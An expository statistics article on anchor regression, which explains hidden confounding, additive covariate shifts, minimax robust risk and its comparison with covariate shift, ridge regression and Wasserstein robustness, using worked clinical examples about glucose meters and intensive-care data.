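# Additive covariate shifts, minimax robustness and anchor regression

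## Background: regression, hidden confounding and changing environments

Anchor regression fits a linear predictor to data from several settings in a way that limits its errors in a new setting where the inputs have shifted. It addresses distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit a predictor and the data it is later applied to.

Suppose researchers use patient records from several hospitals to fit a risk score, a formula that predicts how ill a patient will be two days later from blood glucose, blood pressure and other measurements. Another hospital adopts the score, but its glucose readings are higher by about the same amount for every patient. Each prediction therefore changes by that amount multiplied by the formula's glucose weight. Some of the added risk is real if the patients have more glucose in their blood and glucose makes people sicker, but all of it is an error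 if the meter simply reads too high.

Medical statisticians have studied the second possibility fairly closely. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a switch to another manufacturer's glucose monitor, which can shift every reading by a constant because it is calibrated differently. In the paper's simulations with logistic regression, differences in measurement between the development and validation data distorted the predicted risks, in some scenarios so badly that the model would no longer be clinically useful. The simulations don't show how often this happens in practice. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) later proposed a way to estimate the effect on predictive performance in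 advance, using the example of a model that predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes, with body mass index measured inconsistently.

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) pooled nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. They list possible sources of shift between the databases, including recording hardware and software, willingness to prescribe certain drugs, how often staff order laboratory tests, and which patients the database includes. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) cautions that a model may carry over to new patients but not to new measurement practices, so a validation study should examine both. Below, an environment is any setting (a hospital, a city, a laboratory batch, a period) whose data share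 one distribution.

### Least squares

Let $X$ be the vector of $d$ covariates, here the patient's measurements, and let $Y$ be the response, the number to predict. A linear predictor is a vector $b$ of $d$ weights, and its prediction is $X^\top b$. To avoid carrying an intercept around, assume that $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero over the training data as a whole. The risk of $b$ is its expected squared error,

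$$R(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big].$$

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the $b$ with the smallest risk under the training distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]\,b = \mathbb{E}[XY]$, and hence, when the matrix on the left has an inverse,

$$b_{\mathrm{OLS}} = \mathbb{E}[XX^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The matrix $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ is the second-moment matrix of $X$. For any direction $u$ (a vector of length one), $u^\top \mathbb{E}[XX^\top]\,u = \mathbb{E}[(u^\top X)^2]$, so the matrix gives the mean square of $X$ along $u$. It equals the covariance matrix when $X$ has mean zero. If a new environment shifts the mean away from zero, the two matrices differ, because only the second-moment matrix depends on the mean.

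No linear predictor beats OLS on new data from the training distribution. However, OLS does not take causation into account, so it will use a correlation even if it holds only because of how the training hospitals worked.

### Hidden confounding and structural equations

Londschien and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and one would expect them to do so in any hospital. Clinicians give them mostly to severely ill patients, so the drugs are associated with higher mortality in the data. This association comes from the severity of the illness, which the records capture poorly or not at all, and it can change with a hospital's treatment policy.

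A structural causal model makes the difference explicit. It has one equation per variable, and each equation describes how the variable on its left comes about from those on its right. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, use a linear version, which in the notation adopted here reads

$$X = \Gamma H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X^\top \beta^* + \delta^\top H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

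$H$ collects the unobserved variables, the matrix $\Gamma$ and the vector $\delta$ hold their effects on $X$ and on $Y$, and $\varepsilon_X$, $\varepsilon_Y$ and $H$ are independent of one another with mean zero. The vector $\beta^*$ is the causal coefficient. Call $\Gamma H + \varepsilon_X$ the covariate noise and $\delta^\top H + \varepsilon_Y$ the response noise. Because $H$ enters both, the two noises generally correlate, and this correlation is what hidden confounding means here. Substituting the equation for $Y$ into the formula for OLS gives

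$$b_{\mathrm{OLS}} = \beta^* + \mathbb{E}[XX^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[XH^\top]\,\delta .$$

The second term is the confounding bias. It vanishes if $H$ has no effect on $Y$ or no correlation with $X$, and more data do not reduce it. It can also be small when there are many covariates. As Bühlmann and Ćevid point out, if a single hidden variable affects all $d$ covariates by comparable amounts, and the covariates' own noise is modest, the length of the bias vector falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The bias can still matter for prediction in new environments, because a shift that moves all the covariates together, in the same pattern as $H$ does, has a length that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt{d}$ decrease in the bias.

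An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. The textbook kind sets a variable to a chosen value, so its usual causes no longer affect it. A milder kind, the shift intervention, adds an amount to a variable's equation, and the effects carry through the rest of the system. The glucose example shows why one has to specify which equation changes. Starting from an environment with no shift, suppose the patients' true covariates rise by a fixed vector $v$. The response rises by $v^\top\beta^*$ and the prediction by $v^\top b$, so the risk grows by $\big(v^\top(\beta^* - b)\big)^2$. Now suppose instead that the meter adds $v$ to its readings while the patients are unchanged. The response stays the same, and the risk grows by $(v^\top b)^2$. The causal coefficient $b = \beta^*$ keeps the risk constant in the first case, but in the second only $b = 0$ does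 so for every $v$. The additive shift model, in which an environment adds a vector to the covariates and the response equation stays fixed, describes the first case.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, work through a small example that is handy for checking intuitions. It has one covariate and one hidden variable:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

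Here $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent standard normal variables, and $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $A$ can represent two training hospitals, the first with higher glucose than the second, and $H$ can represent illness severity. The causal coefficient is 1. The second moment of $X$ is 3 and $\mathbb{E}[XH] = 1$, so the bias is $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 \cdot 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and the OLS coefficient is about 1.67. OLS gives glucose too much weight because high glucose is also a sign of severe illness.

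### Instruments and projections

Since $A$ in this example has nothing to do with $H$, it offers a way around the confounding. To use it one needs the linear projection of a variable $Z$ onto $A$, that is, the linear function of $A$ that comes closest to $Z$ in mean square:

$$P_A Z = \mathbb{E}[ZA^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]^{-1} A .$$

When $A$ encodes environment labels, $P_A Z$ is the mean of $Z$ within the environment, and $Z - P_A Z$ is the deviation from that mean. The two parts are uncorrelated, so for a single variable $\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = \mathbb{E}[(P_A Z)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(Z - P_A Z)^2]$, where the first term is the variation between environments and the second is the variation within them.

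An instrumental variable (IV) is an observed variable $A$ that influences $X$, has no direct effect on $Y$, and is independent of the hidden variables. Two-stage least squares first regresses each covariate on $A$ and keeps the fitted values $P_A X$, which contain only the variation in $X$ caused by $A$ and so do not depend on $H$. It then regresses $Y$ on those fitted values, which means choosing $b$ to minimise $\mathbb{E}[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2]$. In the example $P_A X = A$, and the regression of $Y$ on $A$ has slope 1, the causal coefficient. With several covariates, the method needs at least as many linearly independent instruments as covariates, and together they must shift $X$ in every direction. Two hospitals provide only one contrast, which is not enough to identify twenty coefficients. More generally, *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*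 (2025) states that, in the additive shift setting, the data identify $\beta^*$ only along the directions in which the training environments shifted. The assumption of no direct effect on $Y$ is also hard to defend for a variable like a hospital label, because hospitals differ in their treatments and patients as well as in any one measurement. Anchor regression also uses an observed variable $A$ but allows it to affect $Y$ directly, so it no longer guarantees recovery of $\beta^*$.

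### The minimax problem and its two extremes

If the aim is to predict well in new environments, recovering $\beta^*$ may be more than one needs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues start from a more general problem. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of distributions of $(X, Y)$ that might turn up in use, and choose

$$\min_{b}\ \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big].$$

The class $\mathcal{F}$ is the robustness set, and the inner maximum is the robust risk of $b$. This risk, and therefore the $b$ that minimizes it, depends on what $\mathcal{F}$ contains.

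If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the training distribution, the solution is OLS. At the other extreme, if $\mathcal{F}$ contains every intervention on the covariates, however strong, the causal coefficient $\beta^*$ is the only predictor with a finite robust risk. The error of a predictor $b$ is $X^\top(\beta^* - b)$ plus the response noise. If $b$ differs from $\beta^*$, some intervention shifts $X$ far enough along $\beta^* - b$ to make the risk arbitrarily large. If $b = \beta^*$, only the response noise remains, which interventions on $X$ do not affect. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes the same result in terms of environments. With data from ten countries, for example, the class would include all other countries, provided that a country does not act directly on the response or alter the mechanism that leads from $X$ to $Y$.

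Neither extreme is obviously what a hospital wants. In the example above, replace $A$ by a fixed shift $t$ in the new environment. A short calculation gives the risk of a coefficient $b$ as $(1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1$, with these values:

| Coefficient | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ (as in training) | $t = 1.8$ | $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS, $b \approx 1.67$ | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| In between, $b = 1.38$ | 3.77 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 6.08 |
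| Causal, $b = 1$ | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same risk in every environment, but OLS has lower risk until the shift exceeds 2, twice the largest shift in the training data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues examine a shift of 1.8, for which the best coefficient is about 1.38, between the OLS and causal coefficients. They propose protecting against shifts up to a chosen strength, which leads to intermediate predictors like this one.

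The causal coefficient also protects against only some interventions, so which estimator is robust depends on the shifts considered. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues let the shift act on the hidden confounder instead of on $X$, the direct causal effect did worse than OLS at every strength they plotted. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains independent, mean-zero measurement errors in the covariates up to a given variance, the minimax solution is ridge regression, which adds a multiple of $\sum_k b_k^2$ to the squared error and so pulls the weights towards zero. This agrees with the case of the miscalibrated meter.

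### From Haavelmo to anchor regression

The idea that a structural equation can stay valid when other parts of the system change comes from econometrics. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo showed that a coefficient in such an equation need not equal any regression slope, and he explained its meaning with an example from government planning. If the government holds income at a given level, one rewrites the income equation and leaves the consumption and investment equations unchanged. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, regards this as the basis of all the formalisms of causal inference now in use, including his own. It was therefore already known that causal variables give stable predictions. On Bühlmann's account, the reverse step, inferring causes from observed stability, came only in 2016, with the invariant causal prediction of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen.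 Their method tests which sets of covariates predict the response in the same way in every environment, and keeps the covariates that all the accepted sets share. It requires exact invariance, and will typically select no covariates if the environments act directly on the response. Rothenhäusler and colleagues relaxed this requirement to a penalty in anchor regression, which appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2021.

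### Comparing the size of shifts

With several covariates, a shift has a direction as well as a size, so the bound on its strength has to be a matrix instead of the single number used for one covariate. For symmetric matrices $S$ and $T$, we write $S \preceq T$ if $T - S$ is positive semidefinite, which means that $u^\top S u \le u^\top T u$ for every vector $u$. If $S$ and $T$ are the second-moment matrices of two random shifts, $S \preceq T$ means that the first shift is no larger than the second, in mean square, in any direction. A fixed shift $v$ has second-moment matrix $vv^\top$.

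The condition $S \preceq \gamma T$ allows test shifts only in directions that varied in training. For example, suppose the covariates are glucose and blood pressure, and the training hospitals differed only in glucose, so that $T = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$. A test shift with $S = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0)$ satisfies $S \preceq 4T$. The factor 4 applies to squared lengths, so it allows glucose shifts twice as long as those in training. A test shift with $S = \mathrm{diag}(0, 0.01)$ changes blood pressure only slightly, but it fails $S \preceq \gamma T$ for every $\gamma$ because the blood pressure entry of $\gamma T$ is always zero.

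## The additive shift model and the assumption of invariant noise

The two-hospital example has a single covariate, but the same structure works for any number of covariates and environments. In environment $e$, the covariates and the response satisfy

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = X_e^\top \beta^* + \xi .$$

Here $A_e$ is the additive shift, $\eta$ the covariate noise and $\xi$ the response noise. The shift is independent of the pair $(\eta, \xi)$. The assumption of invariant noise is that this pair has the same joint distribution in every environment. Both noises have mean zero and finite variance, and they may be correlated. The covariance matrix of $\eta$ is $\Sigma_\eta$, the vector of covariances between $\eta$ and $\xi$ is $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$, and the variance of $\xi$ is $\sigma_\xi^2$. Environments differ only in the distribution of the shift $A_e$, and the shift can be a fixed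 vector, a random vector or zero.

$A_e$ is unobserved, but if one training environment has no shift, comparing the others with it gives the mean and covariance of their shifts. The mean of $X_e$ is the mean of $A_e$, and the covariance of $X_e$ exceeds that of the unshifted environment by the covariance of $A_e$. Only these moments of the shift matter here, because the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on means and covariances.

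### Deriving the model from structural equations

A shift intervention on one covariate can also move others further along the causal chain. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang show that the model above still holds when it does. They start from the structural equations

$$X = B_{XX}X + B_{XY}Y + B_{XH}H + Z_e + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = B_{YX}X + B_{YH}H + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad H = \varepsilon_H,$$

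in which $Z_e$ is the intervention in environment $e$, independent of all the $\varepsilon$ terms. The covariates may affect one another, and the response may affect covariates. The equations only need to have a unique solution, as they always do when there are no causal loops.

The equation for $Y$ already has the right form, with $\beta^* = B_{YX}^\top$ and $\xi = B_{YH}H + \varepsilon_Y$. For the covariates, stack the three equations, let $B$ be the full matrix of coefficients and solve the system with $C = (I - B)^{-1}$. The block of the solution that belongs to $X$ is

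$$X = \underbrace{C_{XX}Z_e}_{A_e} + \underbrace{C_{XX}\varepsilon_X + C_{XY}\varepsilon_Y + C_{XH}\varepsilon_H}_{\eta} .$$

The matrix $C_{XX}$ gives the total effect, along every causal path, that an intervention on each covariate has on all the covariates. The additive shift $A_e$ is therefore the total change that the intervention $Z_e$ produces in the covariates.

A small case with no hidden variable shows what the algebra does. Let glucose $X_1$ raise severity $Y$, and let severity raise heart rate $X_2$:

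$$X_1 = Z_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + Z_2 + \varepsilon_2 .$$

Substitution gives $X_2 = Z_1 + Z_2 + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_2$. Raising glucose by one unit thus produces the shift $A = (1, 1)$, although the intervention does not act on heart rate directly. The causal coefficient is $(1, 0)$. The noise in $X_2$ contains $\varepsilon_Y$, which is also the response noise, so $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlate even without a hidden confounder. In the general case, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) splits the covariance between covariates and response noise into a part from hidden variables and a part from the response's own effects on the covariates. Both parts are the same in every environment. The derivation requires only that the shift be uncorrelated with the noise, which is weaker than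 independence.

### Where the premises hold and where they fail

In the earlier one-covariate example, where $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, the OLS coefficient is 1.67 and the causal coefficient is 1.

**Additivity.** A glucose drip that raises every patient's level by the same amount is an additive shift. An insulin pump that holds every patient at a set level is not an additive shift, because glucose no longer depends on its usual causes. If the pump holds everyone at the old average, then $X = 0$ and $Y = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, and every coefficient has a risk of 5. The risk of OLS rises from 3.22 to 5, although average glucose has not changed, because glucose no longer carries information about illness. Gene knockouts, which Kostin and colleagues use as environments in their experiments, are arguably more like the pump than the drip.

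**Independence of shift and noise.** One can always write the pump's effect as an addition, with $A = -\eta$, but this shift depends on the noise, so independence is a more restrictive assumption than additivity. It holds if a hospital's protocol or a lottery sets the amount added, but fails if clinicians give more insulin to sicker patients. If they lower glucose by exactly as much as the illness raised it, then $A = -H$, which has a second moment of 1, and the risk of OLS is 5.44. An independent shift with the same second moment gives a risk of 3.67, so a guarantee that assumes independence would understate the risk.

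**Linearity.** Over a narrow range of glucose, severity may well rise by about the same amount per unit. Over a wide range it probably does not, since very low glucose is dangerous too. If $Y = X^2 + \xi$ and the noise in $X$ is symmetric and independent of $\xi$, the best straight line in a hospital with mean glucose $\mu$ has slope $2\mu$, so no single coefficient suits every hospital. Berarducci and colleagues drop the linearity assumption and describe environments only by the second moments of $(X, Y)$. They bound the second-moment matrix of a new environment by the average of two training matrices plus a multiple of a positive semidefinite version of their difference. For linear predictors this gives an exact worst-case risk and requires only finite second moments. But the bound no longer refers to any mechanism, so it is hard to judge whether a given intervention stays within it.

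**Invariant noise.** Two wards that receive patients at random from the same queue should have the same noise distribution, but the distribution will be different in a referral hospital, where illness varies more. If the variance of $H$ doubles there, the risk of the causal coefficient rises from 5 to 9. Extra variation in glucose that is unrelated to illness doesn't violate the assumption, because it is part of $A_e$. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) lets the noise distribution change between environments, including the noise of the response. It instead requires one training environment whose noise has the smallest second moment in every direction, and it uses the variance shifts in the other environments.

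The model assumes that no shift acts directly on the response $Y$. A treatment that works entirely through glucose leaves the equation for $Y$ unchanged, but better nursing that lowers everyone's severity by two points changes it. Berarducci and colleagues simulate a violation in which the second environment shifts $Y$ and two covariates, one of which is an effect of $Y$. Their estimator would approach the causal coefficient, $(1, 0)$, if $Y$ had no shift of its own. Instead, it tends to about $(0.44, -0.92)$, because the covariate that $Y$ affects picks up the shift in $Y$ and so helps predict $Y$ without causing it.

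**No shift in hidden confounders.** This premise fails whenever a hospital simply has sicker patients. Add $t$ to $H$ in the one-covariate example, with $A = 0$, and the risk of a coefficient $b$ becomes

$$(3-b)^2(t^2+1) + (1-b)^2 + 1 .$$

At $t = 1$, the causal coefficient has a risk of 9 and OLS has a risk of 5. The risk does not depend on $t$ when the coefficient is 3. OLS lies between this value and the causal coefficient, so moving from OLS towards the causal coefficient increases the risk. Anchor regression can protect against some shifts in $Y$ or $H$, provided that the anchor caused shifts of the same kind in the training data.

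An example from Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, makes the point with covariates that a modeller might include or leave out. The response has two causes, $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, but only $C_2$ is observed. A third variable, $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, is an effect of both causes and works as a proxy for $C_1$. All the noise terms and causes are independent standard normal variables. With least squares fitted on unshifted data, a short calculation gives these risks:

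| Test environment | $C_2$ only | $C_2$ and the proxy $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ raised by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to $X$ | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The causal predictor does better under the added noise, which is an additive shift in a covariate and satisfies all the premises, but much worse under the shift in $C_1$, which acts on a hidden confounder. Zuo and Wang think missing causes of this kind help explain why predictors restricted to causal covariates often fail to beat ordinary regression on real data, even when the test environment is quite different.

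Some failures leave traces in the training data. Under the premises, $\mathbb{E}[X_e(Y_e - X_e^\top\beta^*)] = \Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ in every environment, and subtracting this equation for environment $f$ from the one for environment $e$ gives

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[X_eX_e^\top] - \mathbb{E}[X_fX_f^\top]\big)\,\beta^* = \mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] - \mathbb{E}[X_fY_f] .$$

The equations from two environments that differ in every direction always have a solution, but it can be wrong, as is the one estimated by $(0.44, -0.92)$ above. A third environment adds $d$ more equations for the same $\beta^*$, which will usually contradict the first set if a premise is false. Checks like this cannot rule out a kind of shift that first appears in the test environment.

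### Why this is not covariate shift

The literature on distribution shift mostly studies a different assumption, called covariate shift. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) defines this as a change in the distribution of $X$ that leaves the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X$ the same. In its regression model, $Y$ is a function of $X$ plus noise that is independent of $X$. The additive shift model also keeps an equation for $Y$ fixed, so the two are easy to confuse.

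They differ when $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlate. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the environment has a pure mean shift $v$. Someone who sees $X_e = x$ and knows $v$ also knows that $\eta = x - v$, and this carries information about $\xi$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_e \mid X_e = x] = x^\top\beta^* + \Sigma_{\eta\xi}^\top\Sigma_\eta^{-1}(x - v) .$$

The right-hand side contains $v$, so moving the mean of the covariates changes the conditional distribution of the response. In the one-covariate example, $\Sigma_\eta = \Sigma_{\eta\xi} = 2$ and the conditional mean is $2x - v$. A patient with a glucose of 2 has an expected severity of 4 in the unshifted hospital, but 2 in a hospital where everyone's glucose is 2 units higher. This reading is high in the first hospital, which suggests severe illness, but average in the second.

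A pure mean shift changes only the intercept of this conditional mean, while a random shift also changes the slope. If $A_e$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $S$, the slope is $\beta^* + (\Sigma_\eta + S)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$. It approaches the causal coefficient as the shifts grow in every direction, because an increasing share of the variation in $X$ is then unrelated to the confounder.

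If $\Sigma_{\eta\xi} = 0$ and the noise is Gaussian, $\eta$ and $\xi$ are independent. Given $X_e = x$, the response is then normal with mean $x^\top\beta^*$ and variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ in every environment, so the model reduces to covariate shift. OLS recovers $\beta^*$ with enough training data, provided the covariates vary in every direction, and there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Without normality, the conditional mean can depend on the shift even when the correlation is zero. For example, if $\eta$ is a standard normal variable and $\xi = \eta^2 - 1$, the two are uncorrelated, but the conditional mean $x\beta^* + (x-v)^2 - 1$ changes with $v$. This makes no difference for linear predictors, since the best coefficient is $\beta^*$ in every environment whenever $\eta$ and $\xi$ are uncorrelated.

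The distinction matters for methods that assume covariate shift. A common one weights each training observation by the ratio of the new density of $X$ to the old one, so that the weighted sample resembles the new population. In the example, weighting the unshifted hospital's data to match a target hospital with $v = 2$ gives the right distribution of glucose, but the conditional mean is still $2x$, whereas the target's is $2x - 2$. Every prediction is therefore too high by 2, no matter how many patients the training data contain.

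Minimax results under covariate shift also address a different problem. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one coefficient vector minimises the risk in both the training and the target population. The gap between a predictor and the optimum is then estimation error, which more data can reduce. With confounding, the minimiser depends on the environment. For a fixed shift $t$ in the one-covariate example, it is $1 + 2/(t^2 + 2)$, which is 2 without a shift and 1.11 at $t = 4$. Even an infinite sample from one environment does not determine the minimiser in another.

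### Measurement error and the ridge penalty

The miscalibrated meter adds an error $W$, independent of $X$ and $Y$, after the response has formed, so the hospital records $X + W$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - (X+W)^\top b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Y - X^\top b]\;\mathbb{E}[W]^\top b + b^\top\mathbb{E}[WW^\top]\,b .$$

The middle term vanishes because $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero. Now allow every error with $\mathbb{E}[WW^\top] \preceq \tau I$, where $\tau$ bounds the mean square of the error in any direction. The last term is at most $\tau\|b\|^2$, with $\|b\|$ the length of $b$, and an error with $\mathbb{E}[WW^\top] = \tau I$ attains this value. The minimax predictor therefore minimises

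$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] + \tau\|b\|^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \big(\mathbb{E}[XX^\top] + \tau I\big)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[XY] .$$

This is ridge regression again, but the errors need not be independent across covariates. Rothenhäusler and colleagues mention that a similar result holds for the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients.

An additive shift instead adds $(b - \beta^*)^\top\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top](b - \beta^*)$ to the risk in the unshifted environment, which pulls $b$ towards the causal coefficient rather than towards zero. In the example, with the two training hospitals pooled, the ridge coefficient is $5/(3 + \tau)$. It equals the causal coefficient, 1, only by coincidence when $\tau = 2$, and it keeps falling as $\tau$ grows.

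Measurement error fits the additive shift model if the covariate is the recorded value. The recorded value causes nothing, so its causal coefficient is zero, and the patient's true glucose becomes a hidden variable that affects both the reading and the response. All the premises then hold for errors in the meter. However, a true rise in glucose is then a shift in a hidden confounder, which the premises exclude. If hospitals differ in both their meters and their patients, the premises fail whether the covariate is the recorded value or the true glucose.

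Unlabelled data from a new hospital cannot show which case applies, because a meter that reads 20 units too high produces the same distribution of readings as a patient population with 20 units more glucose, and only the responses differ.

### Adversarial perturbations and distance balls

Robustness in machine learning often means resistance to an adversary who may change each input by a vector $s$ of length at most $\rho$. The worst squared error for a patient with covariates $x$ and response $y$ is

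$$\max_{\|s\| \le \rho}\big(y - (x+s)^\top b\big)^2 = \big(|y - x^\top b| + \rho\|b\|\big)^2,$$

because the adversary moves $x$ along $b$ in whichever direction makes the existing error larger. The response stays put, as with a faulty meter, and large coefficients are again costly. The adversary also chooses $s$ separately for each patient after seeing the error, which an independent shift cannot do. This is a sensible model of someone tampering with records. For a change that affects a whole hospital it is both too severe, since it assumes malice towards every patient, and too lenient, since $\rho$ limits how far any one patient can move.

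Distributionally robust optimisation bounds the distribution as a whole, protecting against every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. The choice of distance matters a good deal. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the densities of two distributions. If the reference is the observed sample, every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball only reweights the observed patients, so adding a tiny amount to every glucose value can move the distribution outside the ball, whatever its radius. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) intersects balls around two estimated distributions, where the same limitation applies. It uses Wasserstein balls because two f-divergence balls have no distribution in common unless their centres have the same support.

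The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability mass, in root mean square, to turn one distribution into the other, so it can handle values that never occurred in training. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) lists tractable computation and convergence guarantees among the reasons for its popularity. For squared error, if only the covariates may move, the triangle inequality bounds the worst-case root mean square error by $\sqrt{R(b)} + \rho\|b\|$, and moving each patient's covariates in proportion to their error attains the bound. If the response may move as well, $\sqrt{1 + \|b\|^2}$ replaces $\|b\|$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) derives similar penalties for a wider class of losses, with the radius multiplying a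 norm of the transformed coefficients, and approximates the robust problem by an adversarial one.

A distance ball requires only one training environment and no causal model, but it does not depend on the direction of the shift. Shen and colleagues point out that if test environments lie far away in one direction, the ball needs a large radius and then covers many distributions that will never occur. In the one-covariate example, a true rise in glucose of 4 units moves both $X$ and $Y$ by 4, a Wasserstein distance of about 5.66 from the unshifted hospital. In a ball of that radius, the worst-case risk of the causal coefficient is about 105, although its risk under any additive shift is 5. The coefficient that minimises the worst-case risk over the ball is about 0.21. Its risk under the 4-unit shift is about 19, compared with 10.33 for OLS.

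Some methods fall in between. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* still defines the set by a distance, but admits only distributions that preserve the structural equations. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use no distance and instead let a few parameters of chosen mechanisms vary. Their causal models may be nonlinear, but they evaluate a given predictor rather than train a new one. In anchor regression, as Bühlmann describes it, the differences between training environments determine the shape of the robustness set, and the modeller chooses only its size.

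A guarantee that assumes a particular shift mechanism can fail when that mechanism is wrong. If illness severity $H$ rises by one unit, $X$ moves by 1 and $Y$ by 3, a distance of about 3.16. No set of additive shifts, however large, contains this change, because $Y$ moves three times as far as the causal coefficient allows. The causal coefficient then has a risk of 9, rather than the 5 that the additive shift model implies. A Wasserstein ball with a radius equal to that distance does contain the change, so its bound of 45 on the same coefficient's risk holds, though it is loose.

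## The worst-case risk under bounded shifts and the predictor that minimises it

If additive shifts can be arbitrarily large in every direction, only the causal coefficient has a finite worst-case risk. To protect against moderate shifts instead, choose a positive semidefinite matrix $M$ and allow every test shift $A$, fixed or random, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq M .$$

Suppose the covariates are glucose and blood pressure, and $M = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$. A fixed shift $v$ satisfies the bound exactly when $v_1^2/9 + v_2^2 \le 1$, so it can move glucose by 3 units or blood pressure by 1, but not both. A random shift that moves glucose by $\pm 3$ and blood pressure by $\pm 1$, with independent fair signs, also satisfies the bound because its second-moment matrix is $M$, even though each of its values lies outside the ellipse of allowed fixed shifts.

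### From the squared error to the robust risk

Take any predictor $b$ and let $\Delta = \beta^* - b$ be its distance from the causal coefficient. Substituting the equations for $Y$ and $X$ into the prediction error gives

$$Y - X^\top b = X^\top\Delta + \xi = A^\top\Delta + (\eta^\top\Delta + \xi) .$$

The term in brackets has the same distribution in every environment, and only $A^\top\Delta$ changes. Squaring and taking expectations,

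$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(A^\top\Delta)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^\top\Delta\,(\eta^\top\Delta + \xi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\eta^\top\Delta + \xi)^2\big] .$$

Since $A$ is independent of the noise, the middle expectation is the product of $\mathbb{E}[A^\top\Delta]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\eta^\top\Delta + \xi]$. The noise has mean zero, so this product vanishes even if the shift has a non-zero mean. Expanding the other two terms leaves

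$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] = \Delta^\top\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\Delta + \Delta^\top\Sigma_\eta\Delta + 2\Delta^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi} + \sigma_\xi^2 .$$

The shift appears only in the first term, which the bound limits to $\Delta^\top M\Delta$. A random shift with second-moment matrix $M$ reaches this limit whatever $b$ is. The robust risk is therefore

$$R_M(b) = (\beta^* - b)^\top(\Sigma_\eta + M)(\beta^* - b) + 2(\beta^* - b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi} + \sigma_\xi^2 .$$

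Fixed shifts give the same maximum, but the worst shift depends on the predictor. If $\Delta^\top M\Delta > 0$, the shift $v = M\Delta/\sqrt{\Delta^\top M\Delta}$ attains this maximum, since $(v^\top\Delta)^2 = \Delta^\top M\Delta$. It is allowed because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(u^\top v)^2 \le u^\top Mu$ for every $u$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use the same decomposition to prove their result for fixed and random shifts, in a model where the shifts may also act on the response and the hidden variables.

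The formula contains only $M$, the causal coefficient and the second moments of the noise. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* points out that two data-generating processes with the same $\beta^*$ and the same second moments of the noise have the same robust risk for every predictor and every bound. Heavy tails or skewness in the noise affect the robust risk only through the variances and covariances.

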